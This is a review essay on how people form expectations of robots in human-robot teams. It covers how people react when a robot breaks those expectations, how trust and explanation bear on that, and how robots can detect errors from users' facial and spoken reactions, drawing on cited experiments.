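# Explaining mismatches between what people expect of a robot and what it does in human-robot teams

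## Expectations, errors and trust in human-robot teams

A human-robot team consists of at least one person and at least one robot that share a task and depend on each other to finish it. Sometimes the robot does something other than what the people expect. For example, a robot searches a damaged building for survivors after an earthquake while its human partner stays outside with a floor plan and a screen that shows the robot's position. The agreed route follows the main corridor, but halfway along it the robot turns into a side passage. Fallen masonry has blocked the corridor and the robot has found a way around it, but the partner doesn't know this and can't tell whether the robot has a good reason for turning or is lost. The partner must decide whether to wait, ask or take over the controls. The robot's designers must decide beforehand whether the robot should say anything at such a moment,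 and if so, what.

The turn would not have surprised a partner who was steering the robot by remote control. The difficulty arises because the robot chooses some of its own actions while the person still depends on the result. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) sorts a team's functions by whether the human, the robot, or both lead them. A single fault can involve all three kinds. The robot detects the fault and enters a safe mode or starts to recover, a human typically chooses the response, and both carry it out. The partner may therefore have to choose a response to something that only the robot has sensed. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) describe teaming as mostly cognitive and only secondarily physical, because people bring so many conscious and subconscious expectations to their teammates.

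An expectation is a person's belief about what the robot will do next, what it can do, or what it should do. Communication scholars distinguish predictive from prescriptive expectations because people may predict one action but think another is proper. The partner outside the building predicts that the robot will drive straight on because that was the plan, and may also think that it should because they agreed on it. News of the masonry corrects the prediction, but it may do little to satisfy someone who thinks that a robot should ask before it leaves an agreed route.

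A person's expectations come from a mental model, their working picture of the task, the surroundings and the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that members of human teams keep such models of one another, which cover a teammate's intentions and preferences as well as physical state. A robot that plans also has a model, made up of the facts, goals, actions and costs it uses to work out what to do. The person's model of the robot is what they believe the robot's model to be, and they use it to judge whether the robot's behaviour is sensible or odd. In the damaged building, the robot's model includes the masonry, which is missing from both the partner's picture of the corridor and the partner's model of the robot.

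A mismatch is a difference between what a person expects of a robot and what the robot does, regardless of which of them is right. It exists even if the person doesn't notice it, for example because they are looking at a floor plan and don't see the robot make an unexpected turn. If the person does notice the mismatch, it becomes an expectation violation.

### Errors and surprises

Some researchers call every mismatch a robot error, but they define "error" in two ways. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect failures in recorded conversations with robots and voice assistants. It defines an error from the system's perspective as a departure from the behaviour that the robot's design leads one to expect, and from the user's perspective as a departure from the user's mental model of how the robot should behave. It includes both because a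 robot can complete its task and still be a poor teammate if it does the task in a way that goes against what people expected. The definitions overlap, but the detour round the masonry is an error only by the user's definition.

Here, an error is robot behaviour that departs from what its designers intended, and a mismatch is behaviour that departs from what the person expects. Either can occur without the other, which gives four cases.

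| | The person expected it | The person did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acted as designed | The robot drives down the open corridor and searches the rooms in the agreed order. This calls for no explanation; a running commentary would only take up the partner's attention. | The robot leaves the route because masonry blocks it. This calls for an explanation that supplies the fact the partner lacks. |
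| The robot made an error | The robot visits a room and marks it as empty, just as the partner expected, but its camera had jammed and covered only half the room. This calls for a report from the robot and a second search. | The robot loses track of its position and turns into the wrong passage. This calls for an admission, a correction and an account of the cause, and perhaps for work on the partner's trust. |

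A justified detour and a wrong turn look identical on the partner's screen, where each appears as a dot leaving the corridor, but they call for nearly opposite responses from the robot. Apologising for a justified detour gives the partner a reason to distrust a good decision, while presenting a wrong turn as part of a plan may lead the partner to keep relying on the robot in situations it handles badly.

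The jammed camera is worse in one respect. Because the error happens to match what the partner expects, nothing will prompt the partner to ask about it, and a robot that waits for its partner to look puzzled will not get that cue. Users did not react to every error in the recordings that Cao and colleagues labelled, though it is hard to tell from a recording whether they missed an error or let it pass.

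Labelling a robot's behaviour "as designed" also requires knowing what the designers intended, so the two coders who labelled those recordings had to study the system's design first. The design itself can also be bad. Suppose the designers built the robot to take the shortest free path, and that path crosses a floor that is about to give way. The robot then acts as designed, but the partner who objects is right, and an explanation that merely defends the plan would do harm.

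### How people take a surprise, and what it does to trust

Some surprises are welcome. Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher, built expectancy violations theory on this observation, originally to explain nonverbal behaviour between people, such as how close they stand. A person's expectations of an encounter depend on the context, the relationship and the other party's characteristics. When the other party's behaviour deviates from these expectations, the person interprets the act and assigns it a positive or negative value, which the communication textbook A First Look calls the violation valence. According to the textbook, when the act's meaning is unclear, the person relies on the communicator reward valence, a tally of the good and bad in whoever acted. The same ambiguous gesture can therefore seem friendly from one person and intrusive from another. In *Nonverbal Expectancies and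 the Evaluative Consequences of Violations*, Burgoon and Walther studied what people expect by having 622 respondents judge touch, conversational distance and posture. They also examined whether the communicator's attractiveness, status and gender affected these judgements.

An unexplained detour is an ambiguous act in this sense. If the theory carries over, a partner who thinks well of the robot will read the detour as initiative, and one who already has doubts will read it as a fault. Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016), in *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory*, tested the theory on embodied agents, computer characters with a face or a body, that worked with people on a decision. When an agent deviated from expectations in a way people liked, they rated it as more desirable to work with than other partners, including humans. Agents that were unexpectedly bad did no worse than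 agents that were bad in the way people had expected. This suggests that, at least in conversation, the harm comes from the low valuation and surprise adds little to it. The result may not hold for a machine that moves through a building and can hurt someone.

How a person values such an event can in turn affect trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They distinguish it from trustworthiness, which is how the trusting person sees the other party. Trustworthiness has three parts. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so a person may rate a robot highly at driving over rubble and poorly at recognising a survivor. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do the person good. Integrity is adherence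 to principles that the person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, so two people who judge a robot alike may rely on it to different degrees.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about organisations, and only some of their account fits robots well. Ability applies easily. A robot has no goodwill in the ordinary sense, but a partner can still judge whether it puts people's safety ahead of speed, and whether it keeps to agreements and reports truthfully. Separating these judgements is useful because one event can damage any of them. A partner who thinks the robot is lost will rate its ability lower, and a message about the masonry corrects that. A partner who thinks the robot ignores agreements has begun to doubt its integrity, and will want to know why it did not report before it turned.

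Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the robot can do. A human partner who trusts the robot too little takes over the controls during a good detour, while one who trusts it too much accepts a report of "room empty" from a robot with a jammed camera. Trust repair is whatever a robot says or does to restore trust after an event that lowered it. It is an improvement only up to the level of trust that the robot's abilities justify.

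### What people want from an explanation

An everyday explanation is an answer to a why-question. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people give and judge such answers. People tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, so a mismatch naturally prompts a need for explanation. Miller describes everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social.

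Explanations are contrastive because people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the event that happened the fact, and the event the person had in mind instead the foil. Suppose Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. That answers someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not someone who wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either. Similarly, masonry in a robot's path explains why it did not drive straight on, but not why it went left instead of right, or why it did not stop and call its partner. People often leave the foil unspoken, so a robot may have to infer it, perhaps from where the person looks or points. When people do name a foil, they indicate which part of the robot's model they do not understand.

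Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that a question asked out of plain curiosity should be answered with an unbroken causal chain. But they accept that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened, so the dispute matters little for explaining mismatches between what people expect of a robot and what it does.

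Explanations are selective because people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They choose one or two causes from a very large number, largely by contrast, since an explanation only needs to mention what differs between the fact and the foil. The robot's turn depended on its sensor readings, its map, its battery and the way its planner weighs distance against risk, but "Masonry blocks the corridor" is enough to explain it. Miller adds that statistics make poor explanations unless they come with a cause. A partner who hears that side passages usually save time will still wonder what was wrong with the corridor.

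Explanations are social because they pass on knowledge, and the explainer adapts them to what the listener already seems to believe. A partner who has seen the masonry through a drone's camera needs different information, perhaps how long the detour will take. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) connects these ideas to model reconciliation, a method that explains a plan by telling the person which differences between the robot's model and their own model of the robot make the plan look wrong. The robot's plan is contrasted with a foil, which can be any plan that the person's model allows. The explanation is social because it depends on what the person believes about the robot, and selective because it leaves out differences that are irrelevant to the plan.

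The kind of explanation people accept also depends on whether they see the act as intentional. Miller reports work by the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain intentional behaviour mostly by reasons, such as a goal and a belief about how to reach it, and unintentional behaviour by mere causes. A robot that turned because of the masonry can give the reason that it was trying to reach the rooms beyond. If it took the wrong passage because its wheels slipped and its position estimate drifted, it can report only a cause, and a reason made up afterwards would mislead people.

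Miller allows that a system that aims to win trust might sometimes do better to give a convincing but less likely explanation than the true cause. That advice is hard to reconcile with calibrated trust. In an unstable building, the human partner needs to know when the robot is lost, even if that explanation sounds unconvincing.

### Keeping the team's picture current

Even a good explanation resolves only one mismatch at one moment. In "Human-robot teams depend on alignment", a *Nature Electronics* article, Dana Kulić of Monash University and colleagues argue that a team cannot establish alignment once and then rely on it. CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency and a partner in the work, summarised the article in August 2026. By alignment they mean that teammates share a current understanding of what each can and cannot do, of the task and the situation, and of who does what and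 when. A robot's abilities vary with the context, people differ in expertise and priorities, and conditions can change fast, as when falling masonry makes an agreed route a bad one. The obligation is also mutual, since the robot may need to take account of what its partner knows and how busy the partner is.

Kulić and colleagues argue that a robot should give the right teammate the right information at the right time in a usable form, rather than report everything, because messages take up attention. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, found something similar in a simulated search, where a moderate level of explanation served the team best. Chakraborti and colleagues had already argued that teammates should share only necessary information. In their hypothetical example, a robot borrows equipment from a second team with the approval of that team's human member,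 but does not tell its own partner, who already has a heavy workload. This spares the partner a message, but if the partner glances at the screen and sees the robot driving off to collect the equipment, the robot's behavior will not match what the partner expected.

Up-to-date information will not remove every difference, either. *M.I.L.E* (2026), a workshop at the IEEE RO-MAN conference on robots and human communication, treats misalignment as a basic property of human-robot interaction outside the laboratory and counts conflicting goals among its forms. A person may want the fastest search while planners have set the robot to protect its own hardware. The two may then choose different routes even if they have the same information about the corridor. How much alignment a given team needs is an open question. Kulić and colleagues name better measurement as an important next step, to find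 out when a misalignment matters, how it affects performance, and how the answers differ between settings such as a factory and an emergency.

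## How people form expectations of a robot and react when it breaks them

People form expectations of a robot before it has moved. The partner outside the damaged building has seen the robot's tracks and camera, has heard someone call it a search robot, and has probably watched robots in films. The partner uses this to guess whether the robot can climb a staircase or tell a survivor from a heap of clothes. Overestimating the robot's abilities sets the partner up for disappointment, and underestimating them leaves some unused.

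### Where expectations come from

People often misjudge robots because they rely on habits that work well with other people. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, treat trust as a set of expectations about a robot and ask why these so often exceed what the robot can do. A person who looks at the thing you are pointing to has usually understood you, but a robot can produce the same glance with a simple algorithm and understand nothing. People also assume that a robot with one ability has related ones, as a human would. Yet a robot that greets someone with "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to answer the same question, and one that tutors a child may fail to notice that the child is choking on a toy.

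According to Malle and colleagues, a torso, arms and fingers lead people to think a robot can perceive, learn, act and communicate, while eyelashes, skin and clothing suggest that it has feelings and a sense of right and wrong. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that appearance also affects the explanations people expect from a robot. The more human-like the robot, the less often participants had it explain its behaviour by citing the user's instructions. They may have stopped seeing it as a tool that does what it is told, or they may have been reluctant to give it orders, since they also described the more human-like robots as eerier.

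First impressions based on a robot's looks may fade quickly. In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) at the University of Southern California had 61 students at a US military school search simulated towns with a simulated robot scout. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and was wrong about three of the 15. The student then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. The robot looked like a dog in half the missions and like a machine on wheels in the other half. The researchers predicted that students would trust the dog more, because people trust dogs. After the first mission, students trusted the wheeled robot more, by 4.39 to 3.58 on a seven-point scale, perhaps because it seemed to carry better sensors. From the second mission on, looks made no significant difference.

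The fading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers found one significant difference in eight missions, and it was in the opposite direction to the prediction. They also introduced the robot in each mission as a new one, so the students were not getting used to a particular robot. If the students learned anything from one mission to the next, it was that appearance is a poor guide to robots of this kind.

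Advance information can change expectations too. Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, showed 200 people online a film of two or three minutes about a robot in a restaurant. The robot was either Pepper, a humanoid on wheels with a fixed face, or Furhat, a stationary robot with a projected face that moves. In one version all went well, while in the other the robot misunderstood people, shut down halfway and broke social norms, for example by driving between two people who were talking. Viewers then rated how well the robot could see, hear and interpret its surroundings. On a seven-point scale, the median for Pepper was 3.71 after the good film and 2.71 after the bad one; for Furhat it was 4.0 and 2.85. Attitudes to robots in general shifted by 0.4 points at most.

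A point is a large shift for such a short film, but the viewers gave their ratings right after watching it. Someone who has just seen a robot break down may be reporting what they saw more than what they expect next time. Malle and colleagues doubt that information has a deep effect on how people see a robot. They note that people don't read manuals, and they cite a study in which children who had seen the mechanical side of a robot went on treating it as socially as other children did. Both findings can be true if a film changes what people say about a robot but not their quicker reactions to its eyes and speech.

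A robot's behavior also sets expectations. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) compared ways for robots to yield to people in an emergency evacuation. People felt calmest when a robot moved into a niche in the wall. They reacted badly to a robot that moved off purposefully but ignored the niche. The proposed explanation is that purposeful movement had suggested that the robot understood the space, whereas freezing in place had not. This interpretation was made after the fact, but if it is right, it creates a difficulty for designers, because every sign of competence raises the standard the robot must then meet.

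The evidence on other sources of expectations is patchy. Malle and colleagues name films and news media as obvious causes of inflated expectations but don't measure how much they add. They also argue that when a robot has a specific job, such as nurse assistant or parking attendant, people expect it to follow the norms of that job. This is reasonable, but measuring the effect would require an experiment that changed only the job title. Experience with chatbots is the least studied source. If people assume that certain abilities go together, someone who talks to a fluent chatbot every day may expect an equally fluent robot to understand the room it is in, though this still needs to be tested.

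### What a broken expectation does

Expectancy violations theory classifies an act by whether the person expected it and whether they liked it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which applies the theory to a chatbot, sets out the four combinations. An unexpected act is a positive violation if the person likes it and a negative violation if they don't, while an expected act is a positive or negative confirmation. Surprise draws attention to an act, so whatever is good or bad about it should matter more. An unpleasant surprise should therefore do more harm than an unpleasant act the person expected, but Burgoon and colleagues did not find this effect with characters on a screen.

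Studies of physical robots give the theory somewhat better support. In 2026, Yigit Topoglu and colleagues had people talk with either an expressive robot or a less expressive one, which at times made mistakes and interrupted them. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that the expressive version lost more trust when it erred. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* adds that the participants were young men from a Western population and that a researcher controlled the robot. It also reports that trust in the expressive version predicted what participants did next, while trust in the less expressive, stationary version did not.

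An earlier result points the other way. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), a fault made no significant difference to trust in a robot that talked, but it lowered trust when the researchers removed the speech. The social robot in Topoglu's experiment may have lost more trust because its errors were conversational, so it failed at what its liveliness had led people to expect. The 2022 comparison is also limited, because finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in the other does not show that speech caused the difference.

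People who expect little of a robot can be pleasantly surprised by it. In a second experiment, Yadollahi and colleagues showed 415 people one of the restaurant films, then a new film in which the same robot failed at its work in a museum. When Furhat explained its failures, viewers who had seen the bad restaurant film responded more favourably than those who had seen the good one. This looks like a positive violation, because viewers of the bad film had little reason to expect a coherent explanation from the robot. The effect does not hold for every robot, since Pepper's explanations hardly changed anyone's view. Most of the other experiments vary only how bad the surprise is. The claim that people respond better to a pleasant surprise than to pleasant behaviour they expected remains largely untested for robots that share physical work with people.

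People also react differently to a robot's errors depending on their attitude to robots. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust during construction-style tasks, where success raised it quickly and failure reduced it sharply. Optimistic participants accepted a single error as a normal part of working with a robot, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct itself. But participants became less willing to give the robot further work after as few as two errors.

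The failures discussed so far have mostly been failures of competence, but a robot can also break an expectation about how it ought to behave. How the theory of trust applies to these cases is contentious. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, argue that a robot can disappoint people but can't betray them, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. On this view, people don't trust robots but only rely on them, as they rely on a bridge. Wacquez and colleagues accept, though, that people still hold robots to norms, and that a breach can upset them much as it would if a human had committed it.

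Experiments suggest that people lose trust in a robot that breaks moral or social norms. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online study in which people worked with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust. Moral violations most reduced their moral trust in the robot and their willingness to work with it again. The effect on willingness is more informative, because a moral violation lowers moral trust almost by definition. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites a navigation study by Garcia Goo and colleagues in which trust fell more steeply when a robot invaded someone's personal space than when it stopped abruptly or took a corner badly. Invading personal space is not purely a social breach, though, because a robot that comes too close may also be about to hit someone.

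The severity of a failure also matters, though laboratories can only test mild ones. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip it. None of these failures could hurt anyone, but trust still depended on the severity of both the current failure and the previous one. *Polite or playful* (2026), which tested the theory on service robots, found that apologies that matched the type of robot worked better after mild failures, but that a polite apology worked best for every type after severe ones. Perhaps people care whether a robot stays in character only when little is at stake.

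### Getting used to an imperfect robot

A partner who has worked with the search robot for a month knows some of its weaknesses, such as losing its position on wet floors. The robot has not improved, but its errors no longer surprise the partner. Several researchers think trust can grow in this way even when the error rate stays the same. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that Alzahrani, Nasir and colleagues (2025), in *What Do the Face and Voice Reveal?*, found this over several sessions with NAO, a small humanoid robot. People reported more trust, smiled more and spoke with a steadier pitch.

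A second study, which shares two of its authors, is less encouraging. Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025), in *The Architecture of Trust*, had 25 people play a card-matching game in four sessions over two days while a NAO gave advice that was wrong about 20% of the time. Trust on a questionnaire stayed flat, at 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first session and 0.67 in the last. What rose, from 0.68 to 0.74, was a score that the researchers calculated from the players' behaviour. They updated it with this rule:

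new trust = old trust + 0.25 × (experience − old trust)

Experience also runs up to 1, so each session closes a quarter of the gap between the old trust and the latest experience. The researchers calculated experience as follows:

experience = 1 − average of |P × C − C × R| − A

P is 1 if the advice was right or the player overrode wrong advice, C is 1 if the player overrode the robot, and R is 1 if the risk was high. A is the average difference between the number of failures the player expected and the number that occurred.

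When a player follows the advice, C is 0 and the middle term vanishes, whether the advice was good or bad. If the robot also fails as often as expected, experience is 1, and a trust of 0.68 rises to 0.76. Part of the rise is therefore built into the formula. Because A ignores the direction of the difference, a robot that fails less often than the player expected loses trust just like one that fails more often, whereas expectancy violations theory would treat the first as a positive surprise.

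*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example of people adapting to an unpredictable robot. In five three-day workshops, spread over more than a year, professional dancers improvised with robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand while a second arm copied the movement for a partner. If the first dancer pushed too fast or too far, a safety limit made the arm lock without warning, which ended the dance. The dancers tried to find the limit by wiggling the arm back and forth, as they might with a human partner, and by questioning the team member who looked after the robots. Neither worked well, so they settled for moving more slowly.

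Two months later, one of the dancers was turning her back on the moving robot arm. When it swung down and touched her, she ducked, and she said afterwards that its lead had been as clear as a human partner's. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite this work as a case of people who came to trust a robot by learning to anticipate it. The original account supports only part of that claim. The dancers learned to read the arm's movements by touch, but they never learned to predict its freezes, and nobody measured their trust. They changed their own behaviour so that the freezes happened less often. This is a good way to work with a robot, but it does not make people's expectations of it more accurate.

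Familiarity with a robot doesn't help if the robot gets worse. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) followed people through five sessions with a robot that learned as it went, using one of three methods. With plain fine-tuning, which tends to overwrite what a system learned earlier, trust fell significantly after the first session and averaged 1.88 on a five-point scale. Trust held up much better with the other two methods, averaging 2.86 and 2.67. Varied failures also seem to hurt. In the puzzle experiment, three different failures lowered people's view of the robot's intelligence more than the same failure three times. People can learn a stable weakness and plan around it, so a software update that replaces it with a new one may reduce trust more than its designers expect.

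### Measuring the gap

The obvious method is to ask people what they expect of a robot before they meet it and again afterwards, but the results depend heavily on the question. Yadollahi and colleagues used a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to robots before and after, which can detect a change in general attitude but not what someone expects this particular robot to do next. They also collected ratings of the robot's own abilities, which came closer to measuring that. In the museum experiment, however, people gave those ratings only once, after the failure, so the gap between expected and observed ability can be measured only between groups, not for each person. Asking beforehand would fix this, but the question itself may make people think about abilities they would otherwise have taken for granted.

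Questionnaires also miss assumptions people don't know they hold. Malle and colleagues note that people's spontaneous reactions to a robot can differ from their stated beliefs about its mind. Researchers can watch behaviour instead, for instance by counting how often people follow the robot's advice, but people can follow a robot more often while trusting it less. When the scout in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave no indication of its confidence, students followed it 89% of the time and rated their trust at 2.99 out of 7. When it stated its confidence, they followed it 79% of the time and rated their trust at 5.07.

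Bodily signals are also hard to interpret. In Topoglu's experiment, oxytocin, a hormone many people associate with bonding, rose when the robot erred, while trust fell. The rise may only reflect attention to a social event.

Studies also involve a trade-off between sample size and realism. *Understanding the effects of robots' errors on people's trust in HRI* combined an interactive storyboard, which 154 people worked through, with a physical robot that six people met repeatedly over three weeks. The storyboard cannot show how people react to a real robot beside them, and six people are too few to support broad conclusions about other people. Researchers could measure the mismatch more directly by stopping the task at set points, asking the person to predict the robot's next action, and comparing the prediction with what the robot does. This would interrupt the work.

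### Finding unstated expectations before building the robot

Designers can look for some mismatches before there is a robot to test. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, propose a procedure called robot task analysis, which begins with interviews adapted from the training of human workers. An expert breaks the task into three to six steps, describes the knowledge behind each decision, and talks through a difficult case. Experts tend to leave out whatever has become automatic, so the designers should also watch them at work. Next, the designers and future users list the expectations that apply, starting from a general set that people have of one another, such as that fast movement signals urgency and that people look at the object they are about to use. Leahy and Siu drew this set partly from research on infants, whose reactions to unexpected events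 reveal what they expect.

The designers then propose a robot and check it against the list in an expectations matrix, with one row for each expectation and one column for each part of the design. Leahy and Siu fill in a few rows for a self-driving car. They also mention a searching robot whose route looks inefficient because it goes wherever it is most likely to find something and updates those probabilities after every look. Applying their example to the damaged building could give a row like this.

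| Expectation | Motion planner | Task planner | Communication with the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves efficiently towards its goal. | Keep the path between rooms short and smooth. | Conflict: the robot will pass some rooms and double back. Keep this, because it finds survivors sooner. | Before the search, tell the partner that the robot will double back, and why. During it, show the next room on the screen. |

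A cell is useful when it shows a conflict between what people expect and what the robot does, because the designers must then decide whether to change the behaviour or warn people about it. Leahy and Siu recommend giving the reason along with the warning instead of leaving users to get used to the behaviour. Some cells stay empty, and some conflicts are impractical to remove.

Leahy and Siu have not yet tested whether the procedure saves design work or prevents users from rejecting a robot. Their general list describes what people expect of other people, and they note that several entries may not hold for neurodivergent users or outside Western countries. The list would omit expectations based on the robot's appearance, such as that a robot with a large camera can see in the dark. Designers would have to add those entries themselves after showing the robot to people who have never worked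 with it.

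## Noticing a mismatch from what people do and say

A robot has to detect a mismatch before it can explain it. Most robots check for faults by comparing their sensor readings with expected values set by their designers. This check can detect a slipping wheel or an empty gripper, but it misses the mismatch caused by the detour round the masonry, because every reading is normal during the detour and no sensor measures what the human partner expects.

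Mismatches of this kind are common. In the recordings that Cao and colleagues labelled, the coders marked 414 departures from the system's design and 224 occasions when users interrupted to correct a machine that wasn't behaving as they expected. The two sets overlap, but a robot that looked only for departures from its design would miss some of the users' corrections. Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, sort errors by whether the robot, other people, both or neither recognise them. They see the best opportunity in errors that only other people recognise, because their reactions give the robot new information.

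Researchers call these reactions social signals. They are the facial expressions, gaze, speech and movements that show, often unintentionally, how people react to an event. A robot can use them to notice a problem without having a list of everything that can go wrong with a task, but it also has to work out what the person is reacting to.

### From a facial movement to a question

Much of the early work used humanoid robots in conversation, so it was unclear whether people would react with facial expressions to a bare mechanical arm. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) had 23 people guide an arm by hand, believing they were teaching it to unpack boxes of pasta. The researchers had actually programmed all its movements, so that it set the first box down properly and dropped the second. On average, people's faces changed half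 a second after the drop and took nearly 12 seconds to return to normal.

The researchers described facial expressions using action units, a standard set of small muscle movements. Of the 17 they measured, 16 differed significantly in strength between the error and the rest of the task. The exception was the lowered brow, which many people would consider the obvious sign of displeasure. Two participants showed no visible reaction, and two others reacted whenever the arm picked something up. A detector trained on the remaining 19 participants missed the error with the two who showed no reaction and raised two false alarms per trial with the two who reacted to every pickup.

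That detector only logged its results. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a later version into a working robot arm that could stop and speak.

1. Two cameras film the user's face and a microphone picks up speech. Software converts the video into action units and the speech into text.
2. At each moment, a model trained on recordings of people reacting to robot errors judges whether the face looks like such a reaction. If the answer is yes for more than half of a four-second window, the system flags a possible error. A twitch is too short to trigger it.
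3. A language model sorts what the user says. It treats a plain report, such as "You made a mistake", as an error straight away. A remark that only hints at one, such as "you missed it", becomes a possible error.
4. The system checks whether the robot was moving at the time of the reaction or had moved in the three seconds before it. If not, it discards the flag, since the user was probably reacting to something else.
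5. If the flag survives, the robot pauses and puts a yes-or-no question to the user, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" The question never mentions an error, because the researchers did not want users to start thinking of the robot as error-prone.
6. If the user says something is wrong, the robot apologises and runs a recovery routine that the researchers wrote in advance. If the user says all is well, the system becomes less sensitive to facial reactions for a while and then gradually returns to its original setting.

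Stiber and colleagues tested this on 28 people. Fourteen worked with the full system, and the other 14 with a robot that learned of an error only when they reported it in their own words. In an assembly task, participants asked the robot for coloured pipes and built a bench from them. The robot once failed to grasp a pipe and once picked the wrong one. In a packing task, the robot put a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies and stopped for seven seconds between two boxes with a pair of earbuds in its gripper. The researchers included the pause because some people might not regard it as an error.

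In assembly, the full system took an average of 8.98 seconds to detect errors, compared with 11.22 seconds for the robot that relied on reports alone. People's faces and stray remarks led to 38.5% of the full system's detections, and direct reports led to the rest. Participants were also more satisfied with how the full system handled errors, giving it a median rating of 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5 for the other robot. In packing, a task the face model had not been trained on, the full system took 4.78 seconds and the reports-only robot took 6.74. Faces and stray remarks led to 53.8% of the full system's detections in that task.

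Two seconds is a modest gain, and its source is uncertain. In packing, the implicit signals were no faster than direct reports from the same group. But people who worked with the full system reported errors after 4.04 seconds on average, compared with 6.74 in the other group. Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot that asks questions prompts people to speak up faster. A simpler possibility is that when someone was slow to report an error, the face model often detected it first, so only the quick reports remained. The average would then fall even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

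The full system detected every error in both tasks, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers counted only the errors that users said they had observed, so a mismatch that someone forgot or thought too trivial to mention could not count as a miss. An error also counted as detected if the user reported it directly, and in assembly the simpler robot caught every error too. The researchers did not publish the number of false alarms, but they say that participants took the unnecessary questions well. One thought the robot asked only when it was unsure of what it had done, when in fact it was responding to the participant's face.

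### A coffee robot in a corridor

In a laboratory, people have little to look at except the robot. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university corridor for about three weeks, with no researcher standing by. Passers-by who took part agreed to be recorded, ordered on a touch screen and watched the arm work. The arm made one of four planned errors at random, such as leaving out the capsule or the cup, and then corrected it. It also made unplanned errors that it couldn't correct. The researchers recorded 49 people in 39 interactions, with 43 errors.

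All but one of the errors (97.67%) drew a reaction, but the first sign of a reaction came on average 18.81 seconds (standard deviation 36.56) after someone could first have recognised the error. This wide spread suggests that many people reacted fairly soon and a few very late. Some were looking at their phones or had walked off, and a missing capsule is easy to overlook until the cup turns out to contain hot water. A signal that may arrive 20 seconds late is of little use to a robot about to drive onto a weak floor.

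A high reaction rate means that errors often lead to reactions, but a detector has to work out whether an error caused a given reaction. In the corridor, people also reacted to the arm when it did its job properly, to one another, to friends walking past and to their phones. They smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled during the error-free parts of 62% of the interactions. Grimacing and freezing were more informative, because people grimaced at 21% of errors and froze at 14%, and did neither at other times. They stepped in to help the arm in 44% of cases, again only after errors. Helping is good evidence that someone thinks the robot has gone wrong, but the arm could not recognise the help, and some helpers caused new errors, for which they blamed the robot.

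Some participants mistook three of the arm's designed behaviours for errors. It gripped the cups tightly so as not to drop them, used two cups at once because a single one would get too hot to hold, and tugged hard at the capsule dispenser. In all three cases there was a mismatch but no error, so a fault check would have found nothing wrong. A detector that treated the resulting frowns as evidence of a fault would have made the arm apologise for behaving as designed.

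People reacted even when nothing went wrong. Seven participants came back for more coffee, and three of them reacted visibly when the arm completed a step it had failed before. One said, "oh it worked this time". They had learned to expect the failure, so the correct action surprised them. The same thing may have happened in a study of a robotic crash cart, which holds a hospital's emergency supplies. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, recorded 41 people as the cart guided them to items and sometimes gave vague, late or wrong directions. Participants later tended to report surprise for successful trials, and confusion, annoyance and frustration for failures. As failures accumulated, confusion became less common and frustration more common. A detector tuned to startled or puzzled faces could therefore work at first but get worse as people get to know the robot.

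This is why Bremers and colleagues advise against reading a fixed meaning into a facial cue, and recommend treating it as something that tends to accompany a failure but, like a yawn, may have other causes. Knowing what the robot was doing can help narrow down the causes. In the 2022 pasta-box experiment and its follow-up, every false alarm was a reaction to something else the robot did, including relief when it acted correctly. The 2025 system added a check on whether the robot was moving, which filters out reactions to a phone or a friend but not relief, because relief also follows a movement.

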